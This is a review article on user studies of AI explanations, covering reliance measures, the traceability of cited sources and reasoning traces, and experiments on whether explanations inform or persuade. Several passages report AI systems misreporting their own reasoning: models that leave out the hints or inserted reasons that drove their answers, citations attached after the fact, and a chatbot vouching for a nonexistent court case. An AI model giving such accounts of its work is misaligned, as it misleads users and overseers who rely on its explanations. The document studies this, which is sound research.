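# User studies of AI explanations: traceable reasoning, cited sources, and whether people use them

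## Explanations, sources and reliance: what the studies test

User studies of AI explanations examine what people do with the material that an AI system displays beside its answers, such as supporting details, links to sources or a record of reasoning steps. Chatbots and AI search engines now routinely supply this material. The usual argument for it is that people who can see the grounds for an answer can tell whether it is sound, and will then follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and machine learning have spent years studying whether people really do this, at first with systems that classified images or scored loan applications and more recently with chatbots.

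User studies make up a small part of research on explainable AI. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new explanation method and 11% as including a user study. The count left out conferences on human–computer interaction, which publish more user studies.

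The chatbot studies use "explanation" broadly. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, apply the word to any supporting details that come with an answer. Such an explanation gives reasons why the answer is correct but need not describe how the model arrived at it. The researchers treat sources separately, though they acknowledge that a link could count as part of the explanation.

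### The parts of an answer

One question Kim and colleagues asked participants was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The table below breaks a response to this question into its parts. The answer, details and links follow the study materials. The reasoning summary is invented, because the study's fictional chatbot, "Theta", did not display one.

| Part | What the user sees | What the user could check |
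|---|---|---|
| Answer | No. | Nothing, without outside knowledge |
| Supporting details | Brazil has about 213 million people and South America about 440 million, so Brazil's share is roughly 48%. | The arithmetic, and whether the conclusion follows |
| Citations | Links to the CIA World Factbook and two statistics sites | Whether those pages give these figures |
| Reasoning summary | Found both populations, then compared the share with two thirds. | Whether the method suits the question |

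An experimenter can remove any row but the first and watch what changes.

The last row needs some care because users of the big commercial products rarely see a model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the long working text that many current models write before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that a different model summarizes the raw trace, that no setting returns the raw text, and that newer models leave out even the summary unless a developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of withholding the raw text and offering an optional summary. Developers who run OpenAI's open model gpt-oss can read the raw trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises them to show users a summary instead, since the trace may contain harmful content or confidential instructions.

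A summary can also match its answer only loosely. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model is asked for the capital of France. The summary mentions perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is one plain sentence naming Paris.

Some explanations have no connection with the working text. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) took answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that exposes its raw trace, and had a second model, DeepSeek V3, write arguments for why those answers were correct. This is an after-the-fact explanation, a justification that a system generates once the answer exists. A user may be unable to tell it from a summary of the reasoning. Whether either makes an answer "traceable" depends on which of the word's several meanings is used.

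### From classifiers to language models

Much of the older evidence concerns classifiers, which assign an input to a category. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found a handful of explanation types in regular use.

The most common type of explanation was feature importance, also called feature attribution, which shows which inputs most affected the result. For a refused loan, this might be a bar chart with long bars for low income and missed payments. Example-based explanations show similar cases, such as earlier applicants with similar finances and the decisions they received. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. For example, the bank's system would have approved the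 loan if the applicant had earned $4,000 more a year.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers have applied feature attribution and counterfactuals to language models. Ordinary chatbot users, though, get explanations in prose. Palod and colleagues argue that this changes the problem. In their account, older systems were reliable in a narrow domain but opaque, and explanation research aimed to win the trust of people who could not follow them. A chatbot talks fluently about nearly anything and readily justifies its answer, right or wrong. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because people accepted wrong answers from classifiers too. Still, it is new for the explanation to come in the same confident language as the answer, and often from the same model.

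A chatbot's written explanation is also less closely tied to the computation behind the answer. An algorithm derives a feature-importance chart from the classifier's own behaviour, however imperfectly, but nothing guarantees that a chatbot's written reasons are what researchers call faithful, meaning that they match what produced its answer. *Reasoning for No Reason* recounts an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints towards wrong answers into multiple-choice questions. The hints swayed the models, which frequently left them out of their written reasoning. Kim and colleagues add that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed responses, and that developers often tune models on human preferences. That is probably why chatbots explain themselves without being asked, and it gives no particular reason to expect the explanations to be accurate.

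### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the user accepts, changes or rejects an answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust and reliance do not always match. Someone may have little trust in a system and still have to use it.

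Trust and reliance often rise and fall together. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped participants' decisions by the level of trust each person had last reported. People accepted more wrong advice when their trust was higher (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and rejected more correct advice when it was lower, which was the stronger link (−0.74 to −0.90). These figures compare averages for groups of decisions, which usually correlate more strongly than single decisions do.

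*PaperTrail* (2026) is a case of the opposite kind. Its 26 participants used a chatbot to work on questions about scholarly papers, once with a baseline interface and once with one that showed claims alongside their evidence. They reported less trust in the language model with the second interface, but their reliance on it did not differ significantly. The sample was small and several participants edited little because they were short of time, so the study could have missed a modest change in behaviour. Still, someone who looked only at the trust questionnaire would have expected a change that the behavioural measure did not detect.

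Reliance on its own is neither good nor bad. It depends on whether the AI is right, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose a user goes through 20 chatbot answers, of which 14 are right and 6 wrong:

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 12 (appropriate reliance) | 2 (underreliance) | 14 |
| **AI is wrong** | 4 (overreliance) | 2 (appropriate reliance) | 6 |
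| **Total** | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which this user did 14 times out of 20. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to automation research by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of machines.

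The total of 14 can mislead, because a second user who accepted all 20 answers without reading them would score the same. The first user rejected a third of the wrong answers and only a seventh of the right ones, which suggests some discernment, meaning an ability to tell the two apart, that the second user did not show. Studies therefore need to report right and wrong answers separately, and researchers have built several competing formulas from the four cells.

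Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Rong and colleagues classify users' rate of agreement with a model as "observed trust", although it measures behaviour and most newer work would call it reliance. Palod and colleagues use "false trust" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which also measures behaviour.

### How the studies work

A typical experiment gives people a task with known right answers and some AI advice, then varies what comes with the advice. Palod and colleagues recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight problems from a hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument about the problems but would rarely be able to solve them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One group saw only the AI's answer. The others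 saw the answer plus either the raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an after-the-fact argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer.

As a behavioural measure, participants judged whether the AI was correct on each problem, earning 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of their base pay. In questionnaires, they rated their confidence, their trust and the helpfulness of the explanation. Half of the AI's answers were wrong by design. If the AI were nearly perfect, people who accepted every answer would almost always be right, and every kind of explanation would appear to work.

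In this between-subjects design, each person sees one condition, and the researchers compare groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the display. Slightly more than 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed used this design.

About 30% used a within-subjects design, in which each participant goes through all the conditions. The rest mixed the two designs. The main experiment by Kim and colleagues was within-subjects. Each of its 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from Theta, whose eight responses covered every combination of three features: a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. To find questions that people could not answer from memory, the researchers wrote 32 from two books of odd facts, tried them on 50 people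 and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. They recorded whether participants agreed with Theta, whether they were correct, whether they clicked a source and how long they took, and asked them to rate their own confidence and the quality of Theta's justification.

A within-subjects design compares each person's responses across conditions, so differences in how trusting people are matter less. It also needs fewer participants, so researchers favour it when experts are scarce. Rong and colleagues cite one study with five radiologists. But an early condition can affect how a person treats later ones. For example, someone who has just used a source to catch a mistake may be warier of the next answer that lacks one.

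Experiments also differ in when the advice appears. In a one-step study, participants see the question and the AI's answer together. In a two-step study, they answer first, then see the AI's answer and may revise their own. Two-step studies let researchers distinguish people who changed their answers after seeing the advice from people who already agreed with it. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps.

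None of this reveals much about what participants are thinking. In a think-aloud study, people describe what they are doing as they do it, and a researcher records and analyses what they say. Kim and colleagues began with a study of this kind, observing 16 people by video call as each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and participants finally agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 attempts, and they agreed with it in 9. It gave no answer in the remaining attempt. Kim and colleagues stress that 16 people are too few to establish a rate, but the recordings showed some of the reasons participants agreed or disagreed. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it for three more rounds and reached the right answer. The researchers used remarks and episodes like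 this to choose which features to vary in the larger experiment.

The field also includes interviews and surveys. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies, of which 65 were purely quantitative, 20 purely qualitative and 36 mixed. Samples ranged from 3 to 680 people, and 81 studies had fewer than 100.

Log studies, by contrast, use very large samples and involve no contact with the users. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. They had a language model label whether the user asked for evidence or confirmation, disputed the answer, or simply carried on. The main attraction of logs is that these people had their own questions and no experimenter watching. But nobody assigned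 them at random to answers with or without sources, so the data can show that a feature and a reaction occur together, but not that one caused the other. The records also omit clicks on sources and searches in another window, so a user who opened the links, found no problems and moved on counts as "accepting", just like a user who read nothing.

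## What it means for reasoning or sources to be traceable

A user who opens a chatbot's link is relying on one of several kinds of traceability. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes a broad definition from the software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which treats traceability as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between two or more things, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. By this definition, a chatbot's answer may be traceable to the page it links to, the steps displayed above it, the documents in the model's training data, or the log of the session on a company's server. It can be traceable to any one of these without being traceable to the others.

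Users mostly meet sources and reasoning, and both come in degrees.

### Two ladders

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether free buses attract passengers. It answers: "Yes. After the town of Millbrook abolished bus fares, ridership rose 18% in a year." It cites the bus company's annual report and shows a short calculation: 2 million trips the year before, 2.36 million the year after, a rise of 0.36 million, or 18%. (Millbrook and its figures are fictional.) The source can fail at any of five points:

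| Source | What the rung requires | How the Millbrook answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The answer refers to a source | It gives the figure alone |
| Can be opened | The user has a link or a full reference to follow | It attributes the figure to "the bus company" and stops there |
| Exists and is relevant | The link leads to a real document on the subject | The model made up the report, or the link leads to a different Millbrook |
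| Supports the claim | The document backs the statement | The 18% in the report is for weekends only |
| Was used | The document helped to produce the statement | The model had the figure from its training and then found a report that matched |

The reasoning has a ladder of its own:

| Reasoning | What the rung requires | How the Millbrook answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The user sees some steps | Only the 18% appears |
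| Readable | The user can follow them | The trip counts sit somewhere in 3,000 words of abandoned attempts |
| Valid | The steps lead to the conclusion | The model divides by 2.36 million, which gives 15%, and still prints 18% |
| Drove the answer | The steps produced the conclusion | The model had settled on 18% before it wrote the calculation |

An answer can pass every rung for sources and still be false if the bus company miscounted its passengers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) likewise notes that a wrong answer can accurately cite a document that is itself wrong. Validity is also harder to judge than the division suggests. If Millbrook opened a new bus line that year, the arithmetic would still be correct, but the step from "ridership rose" to "free buses attract passengers" would not be valid.

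The rungs do not always come in order. A model can use a page and misread it, so that the page shaped the answer without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues deal with this by building support into their definition of a faithful citation. For a statement *s* and a cited document *a*, they set three conditions:

- *a* is among the documents that the system retrieved for the question;
- *a* supports *s*;
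- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

They call the middle condition citation correctness, but "citation support" is a plainer name. Some earlier papers use "faithfulness" to mean support alone, so a high faithfulness score in one paper may not be evidence that the causal condition in another is met.

A user can check support and validity without special access by opening the report, finding the figure and redoing the division. But the user can't check whether the model actually used the source it cites. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that contains this fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then picked a document that supported it. The user sees the same words and the same link in both cases, and distinguishing them requires an experiment on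 the model.

### Wording that suggests evidence

An answer supported only by phrases like "official figures show" or "research has found" has the lowest level of traceability, because the user has no source to open. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes a New York lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a court brief and asked it whether one of the cases it had supplied was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis contained it. The case did not exist, but the lawyer accepted ChatGPT's statement as evidence that it did.

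Real links can also mislead if they are attached to the wrong words. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asked how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. The model attached documents to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months", the only fact the user wanted. The answer looks well sourced at a glance. It could also score well on an average over all its citations, because easy citations for the book's title would count as much as one for the length of the coma.

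Reasoning has the same problem. If an AI displays a line such as "I compared several towns", the user can't check the comparison without seeing which towns and figures it used.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

Many systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages and a language model receives them along with the question and writes an answer. Some systems add citations afterwards by looking for passages that match the finished text. Such a citation may support the claim, but it cannot show where the claim came from. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG. It writes its citations as part of the answer, which gives them a better chance of being faithful.

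Wallat and colleagues gave a model real questions that people had asked online, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short phrase that the model had backed with a citation in its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it onto the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports no claim about penguins, so a model that cited the altered passage for such a claim was probably matching words. They call this suspected behaviour post-rationalization, meaning that the model already has its answer and then finds a passage to cite for it.

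Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it had judged that passage relevant but left it uncited. The rate was 55% for passages it had cited for some other statement, and 12% for random passages. Wallat and colleagues summarize this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is easy to misread. The 57% applies only to altered passages and excludes the roughly one-third of runs in which the planted phrase did not reappear in the new answer. It measures how readily a planted phrase attracts a citation, not what share of the citations in an ordinary answer are unfaithful.

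A reproduction two years later, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), found a much lower rate. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a far smaller open model, and about 500 questions from each of four collections. In one run, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

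Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cites the passage without the planted words, a control that the original experiment lacked. For a passage that the model retrieved but did not cite, the control rate is zero by construction, because removing the words restores the original input exactly. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, the model cited 79% to 90% somewhere in its answer after the planting, but it had cited all of them before, so this high rate doesn't show that the planted words had an effect. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the rate dropped to between 11% and 20%.

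For retrieved but uncited passages, the closest match to ordinary use, the model followed the planted words in 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two Wikipedia-based collections, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the first two rates as roughly one citation in seven, but they warn against quoting a rate from one collection as a property of a model.

The 14.0% and the original 57% come from the same set of questions, so the questions cannot explain the gap. But the studies used different models and planted different phrases, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every run, whether or not the phrase reappeared. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

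Both rates depend on what a moved citation means, and Khan and Bhuyan suggest a more charitable reading. They had instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may just be following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits. It fits the Joker example poorly, because the planted fragment breaks off before it names the role. The test can also wrongly pass a model that answers from memory and then attaches the best-matching passage, since that model might keep its citation when someone plants words elsewhere.

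Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had built from the Qwen model and trained by rewarding correct final answers. None showed a detectable improvement in citations, and one did slightly worse on web text (5.9% against 2.9%). The study was large enough that it would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. The result makes sense because the training doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is correct.

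In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found some supporting evidence in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one, and copied pieces of internal activity from one run into the other to see which pieces switched the citation on or off. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the citation depended heavily on whether the model had matched "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with the production of the answer. The study covers one model and mostly one-fact questions, and it comes from the same research group as the original planting study, which Heuss co-wrote.

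### Whether the displayed steps drove the answer

The experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues showed that a trace can omit a cause of the answer, since models swayed by hints often left them out of their written reasoning. A trace might also have no effect on the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by adding their own text to the trace.

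The researchers chose 50 requests for lists in which one entry was nearly certain to appear. For example, when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace that gave a reason to leave Einstein out, phrased as the model's own thought. The reason was either plausible (pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name) or extreme (he was human and the model hated humans). After the model answered, they asked it why it had not mentioned Einstein. The table gives the averages over the 50 lists.

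| Model | Included the expected item: no insertion | After plausible reason | After extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but when asked about the omission, the models usually gave some other reason, such as to cover a range of fields. Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason most of the time, but even this model rarely disclosed the extreme one.

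The admission rates are probably somewhat too low, because a reply counted only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Hao and colleagues also report asking a follow-up question after all 30,000 altered runs, which would include runs where Einstein was still on the list and the model had nothing to admit. Those runs could have lowered the rate for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the expected item fairly often, but they cannot explain the results for the two Qwen models.

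The reasoning trace did drive the answer here, but the explanation the model gave afterwards left out the cause. This is a problem for ordinary users because the big commercial products withhold the raw trace. Someone who asks a chatbot "why did you say that?" gets the same kind of after-the-fact explanation.

The inserted sentence was a direct order to omit something, and most reasoning is not like that, so its effect does not show that every step in a trace matters. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point during the reasoning in only 32% of queries. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens, or several hundred words, after its answer last changed. The answer hardly ever changed when the model was choosing a software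 tool, but it changed in about half of multiple-choice questions. An unchanged answer does not prove that the later steps had no use, since they may have checked the answer and confirmed it.

Recent models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a user no steps to examine.

### Training data, agent records and legal records

If the chatbot had the Millbrook figure from its training, the real origin of the claim is some document in the training data, perhaps a local newspaper article, regardless of which source the chatbot links to. Ordinarily nobody can find that document. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, explain that training turns text into numerical parameters with no link back to the original documents. Major developers also keep their training data secret. Besides checking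 individual answers, researchers also want this kind of tracing because it could help them follow misinformation or bias back to flawed data, and because it bears on whether a company can honour a person's request to erase their personal data.

Records of what an AI agent did are easier to get. An agent works in many steps, such as searching, running code or calling other software, and a log can capture each one. For the Millbrook question, the log might contain the search query, the three pages the agent opened and the calculation it ran. A reader could use the log to check whether the agent opened a page it linked to, but not whether the page influenced the answer, because a model can receive a document and ignore it.

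In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on such records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a distinction similar to the one between support and use. A tool's output can influence an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false item in the agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Two quite different runs can also end with the same evidence for the same claim. A developer who wants to find the step where an agent went wrong therefore needs the record of the run, not just a list of supporting documents. Wang and colleagues found few reports of records being protected against tampering, a protection an outside auditor would want.

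The European Union's AI Act uses "traceability" in another sense. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, to ensure "a level of traceability of the functioning" that suits their purpose. The logs are meant to help identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result, but not why the system found a match.

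Recital 71, part of the Act's preamble, calls for documentation in addition to the logs. It should cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and how the developer trained and tested it, according to the copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (*Recital 71*). This documentation is for regulators or auditors, and a company could keep all of it in order while its chatbot showed users no sources. The logging duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed obligations for many high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Article 12*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the new dates as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

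Records like these can also be less informative than they look. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to build and release software and AI systems. By default, none recorded a fingerprint computed from the full configuration that ran (the model version, instructions, tools and settings). Many of the AI platforms did keep version numbers, but a version number can stay the same after what it refers to has changed. An auditor may therefore be unable to show from such records that the system a company tested is the one it released.

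The Act covers explanations for individuals separately, in Article 86, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces. People significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organization that used it for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### A checkable argument or a true history

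Sarkar argues that users mostly do not need an accurate account of how a model computed its answer. He accepts that a language model's explanation of its own output does not report the mechanism that produced it, and he proposes calling such an explanation an "exoplanation". People also routinely explain their decisions to each other without describing the activity of their neurons. Users want to know whether an answer is correct and what to do if it isn't. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, needs to know what the formula does, and a description of the model's internals would be a distraction.

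On this view, a chatbot's explanation is an argument, and the user should judge it as one. That seems right for the Millbrook calculation, which is correct or incorrect however the model produced it. It also makes the planting experiments much less worrying. If the annual report gives an 18% rise, the reader can use the link to confirm the figure, even if the model never drew on the report.

Sarkar goes a little further and counts links to web sources as true explanations, because they rest on an authority outside the model. The planting experiments support this only in part, because an outside page is independent evidence for a statement but a poor guide to how the model arrived at it.

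The argument works best when the user can check everything that matters. Suppose the chatbot had found six towns with free buses, and ridership rose only in Millbrook. Every displayed step would be valid and the source would support the claim, yet the answer would mislead. The user could discover this only from a record of what the system found and left out. The user also needs enough expertise to check the source. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that a user may be unable to tell whether a source supports the claim. Such a user has to rely on how the answer was produced, so an unfaithful citation can harm them more.

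Some people need an explanation to show how a system actually reached its output. A researcher who reads traces to catch a model pursuing the wrong goal learns little from a sound argument that played no part in what the model did. Similarly, a bank's system might give a valid case for refusing a loan based on income when the actual reason was the applicant's postcode. The applicant could check every figure, find no mistake, and still not know why the bank refused the loan.

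## Three views of what explanations do for users

Users may not check an answer even when they can, and an explanation may reassure them even if they don't read it closely. Researchers therefore disagree about what explanations are good for. Some expect them to inform people by showing whether an answer rests on good or bad grounds. Others think they mostly persuade people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. A more recent view is that explanations help only when they make an answer easy to check. The experiments behind these views mostly date from 2019 to 2023, and they used classifiers, mock-ups and simulated AIs rather than chatbots.

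### Explanations inform

The hope is that bad answers tend to have bad grounds, and that people will notice the bad grounds. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a case from medicine where this worked. A model had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. When medical experts could see this rule, they suspected that the model had picked up a spurious pattern. Their knowledge of medicine was enough to make the rule seem odd, so they didn't need technical knowledge of the model.

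Some of the best evidence that explanations can do this for a single answer comes from experiments on mushroom picking. A team of psychologists and computer scientists at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, chose the task because mistakes matter (about 30 grams of death cap can kill) and because many edible species have poisonous lookalikes. *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust and Human Behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2022) reports the team's first experiment, in which people imagined gathering mushrooms for a stew with a phone app called Forestly. For each photograph, participants said whether they thought the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. The app was fictitious, but its predictions came from a real image classifier that the team deliberately left fallible.

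*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's own account of the project, reports that all 410 participants saw the most likely species, a percentage for each and whether it was edible. Half also saw two visual explanations. One was a "nearest neighbour" for each candidate species, the photograph of that species that the model treated as most similar to the mushroom being identified. The other was a Grad-CAM heat map, which marked the parts of the image that most influenced the classification. Separately, half of all participants received a short lesson on how the AI worked.

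People who saw the visual explanations made significantly more correct decisions, and their trust better matched the AI's performance. Neither the lesson nor prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI had a detectable effect. Everyone saw the model's confidence percentages, so the explanations helped beyond what people could learn from those percentages alone.

The team repeated the experiment in an artificial forest at an arts festival in Linz. Visitors searched for model mushrooms, scanned them with a tablet and decided which to pick. Among the 328 visitors with usable data, those who received explanations again made more correct decisions. But *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improves Human Decision-Making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports no significant effect on trust or acceptance this time. This mildly supports the view that explanations inform, because people decided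 better without reporting more trust in the app.

Many festival visitors told Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues that they had looked mainly at the nearest-neighbour photographs and found the heat maps hard to use. The researchers therefore tested the methods separately on 501 people online, in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2023). Each of four groups saw either no explanation, nearest neighbours, heat maps, or heat maps with labels linking the marked regions to mushroom-related concepts. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most.

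The researchers had also sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the prediction, and worrying ones, such as a heat map that highlighted only the background. Nearest neighbours and labelled heat maps seemed particularly effective when a right prediction came with a reassuring explanation or a wrong one with a worrying explanation, as one would expect if people were using the explanations as evidence. However, the team chose the mushrooms by hand from hundreds of candidates and deliberately included explanations of both kinds, so we can't learn from the experiment how often wrong predictions would come with worrying explanations in ordinary use. If most came with reassuring ones, using the explanations as evidence would mislead people.

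Explanations can also help professionals. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports two experiments. In one, factory workers made 9,600 judgements about whether electronic products had defects, and in the other, radiologists made 5,650 judgements of chest X-rays. Both groups did better with an AI that gave explanations than with one that did not. The factory workers' median error rate was five times lower with explanations. The participants were experts doing something close to their normal work, which is rare in this literature.

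Results this good are not typical, though. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that explanations add little to the benefit people get from AI advice alone. The effects were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias.

### Explanations persuade

People's accuracy can improve without their getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues looked back at earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In all eight cases they tabulated, the AI would have done better without the human. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. People would also have reached 87% if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

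Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some of the 1,626 crowdworkers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI recommended an answer each time, and was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been correct. Those judging reviews got a bonus for exceeding 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

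The comparison group saw Marvin's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument written by a person. Some versions also gave the case for the runner-up answer, either every time or only when Marvin's confidence was low.

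On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Together, they did better than either the person or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. When highlights explaining the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence score in any of the three tasks.

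On beer reviews and logic questions, a one-sided explanation made people more accurate when Marvin was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average. People usually cite the study for this result, but it did not hold for book reviews, where one-sided highlights raised accuracy by about 5% on the questions that Marvin got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on Marvin less.

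Better explanations did not help much either. One of the researchers replaced the automatic highlights with convincing phrases picked by hand. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked version that adapted to Marvin's confidence called the AI's assistance useful, against 57% of those who saw confidence alone, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. In a sample of comments about how participants had used Marvin, 42% of the people with explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check its reasoning.

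If explanations work by persuasion, they may not need any content. This idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, which Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. For a small job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing.

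Eiband and colleagues ran a similar study with a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the 10 people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of the 10 who saw a real explanation and four of the 10 who saw an empty one. One empty explanation was that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Trust ratings were also similar in the two groups with explanations, and mostly higher than in the group without.

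Ten people per group is very few, and the researchers did no significance tests. The supposedly empty text also contained a promise that people would get the best result from the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. That is a poor argument, but the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

Later studies of placebo explanations give the idea less support. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, assigned 37 teenagers on a mathematics website to a real explanation of why it recommended an exercise, a placebo, or no explanation. The placebo was a statement that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation, and it made no significant difference to trust. Real explanations raised trust on a score that combined several questions, but not when the teenagers were asked directly whether they trusted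 the recommendations. The paper also cites an experiment by Nourani and others in which placebo explanations made people think an image-recognition system was less accurate.

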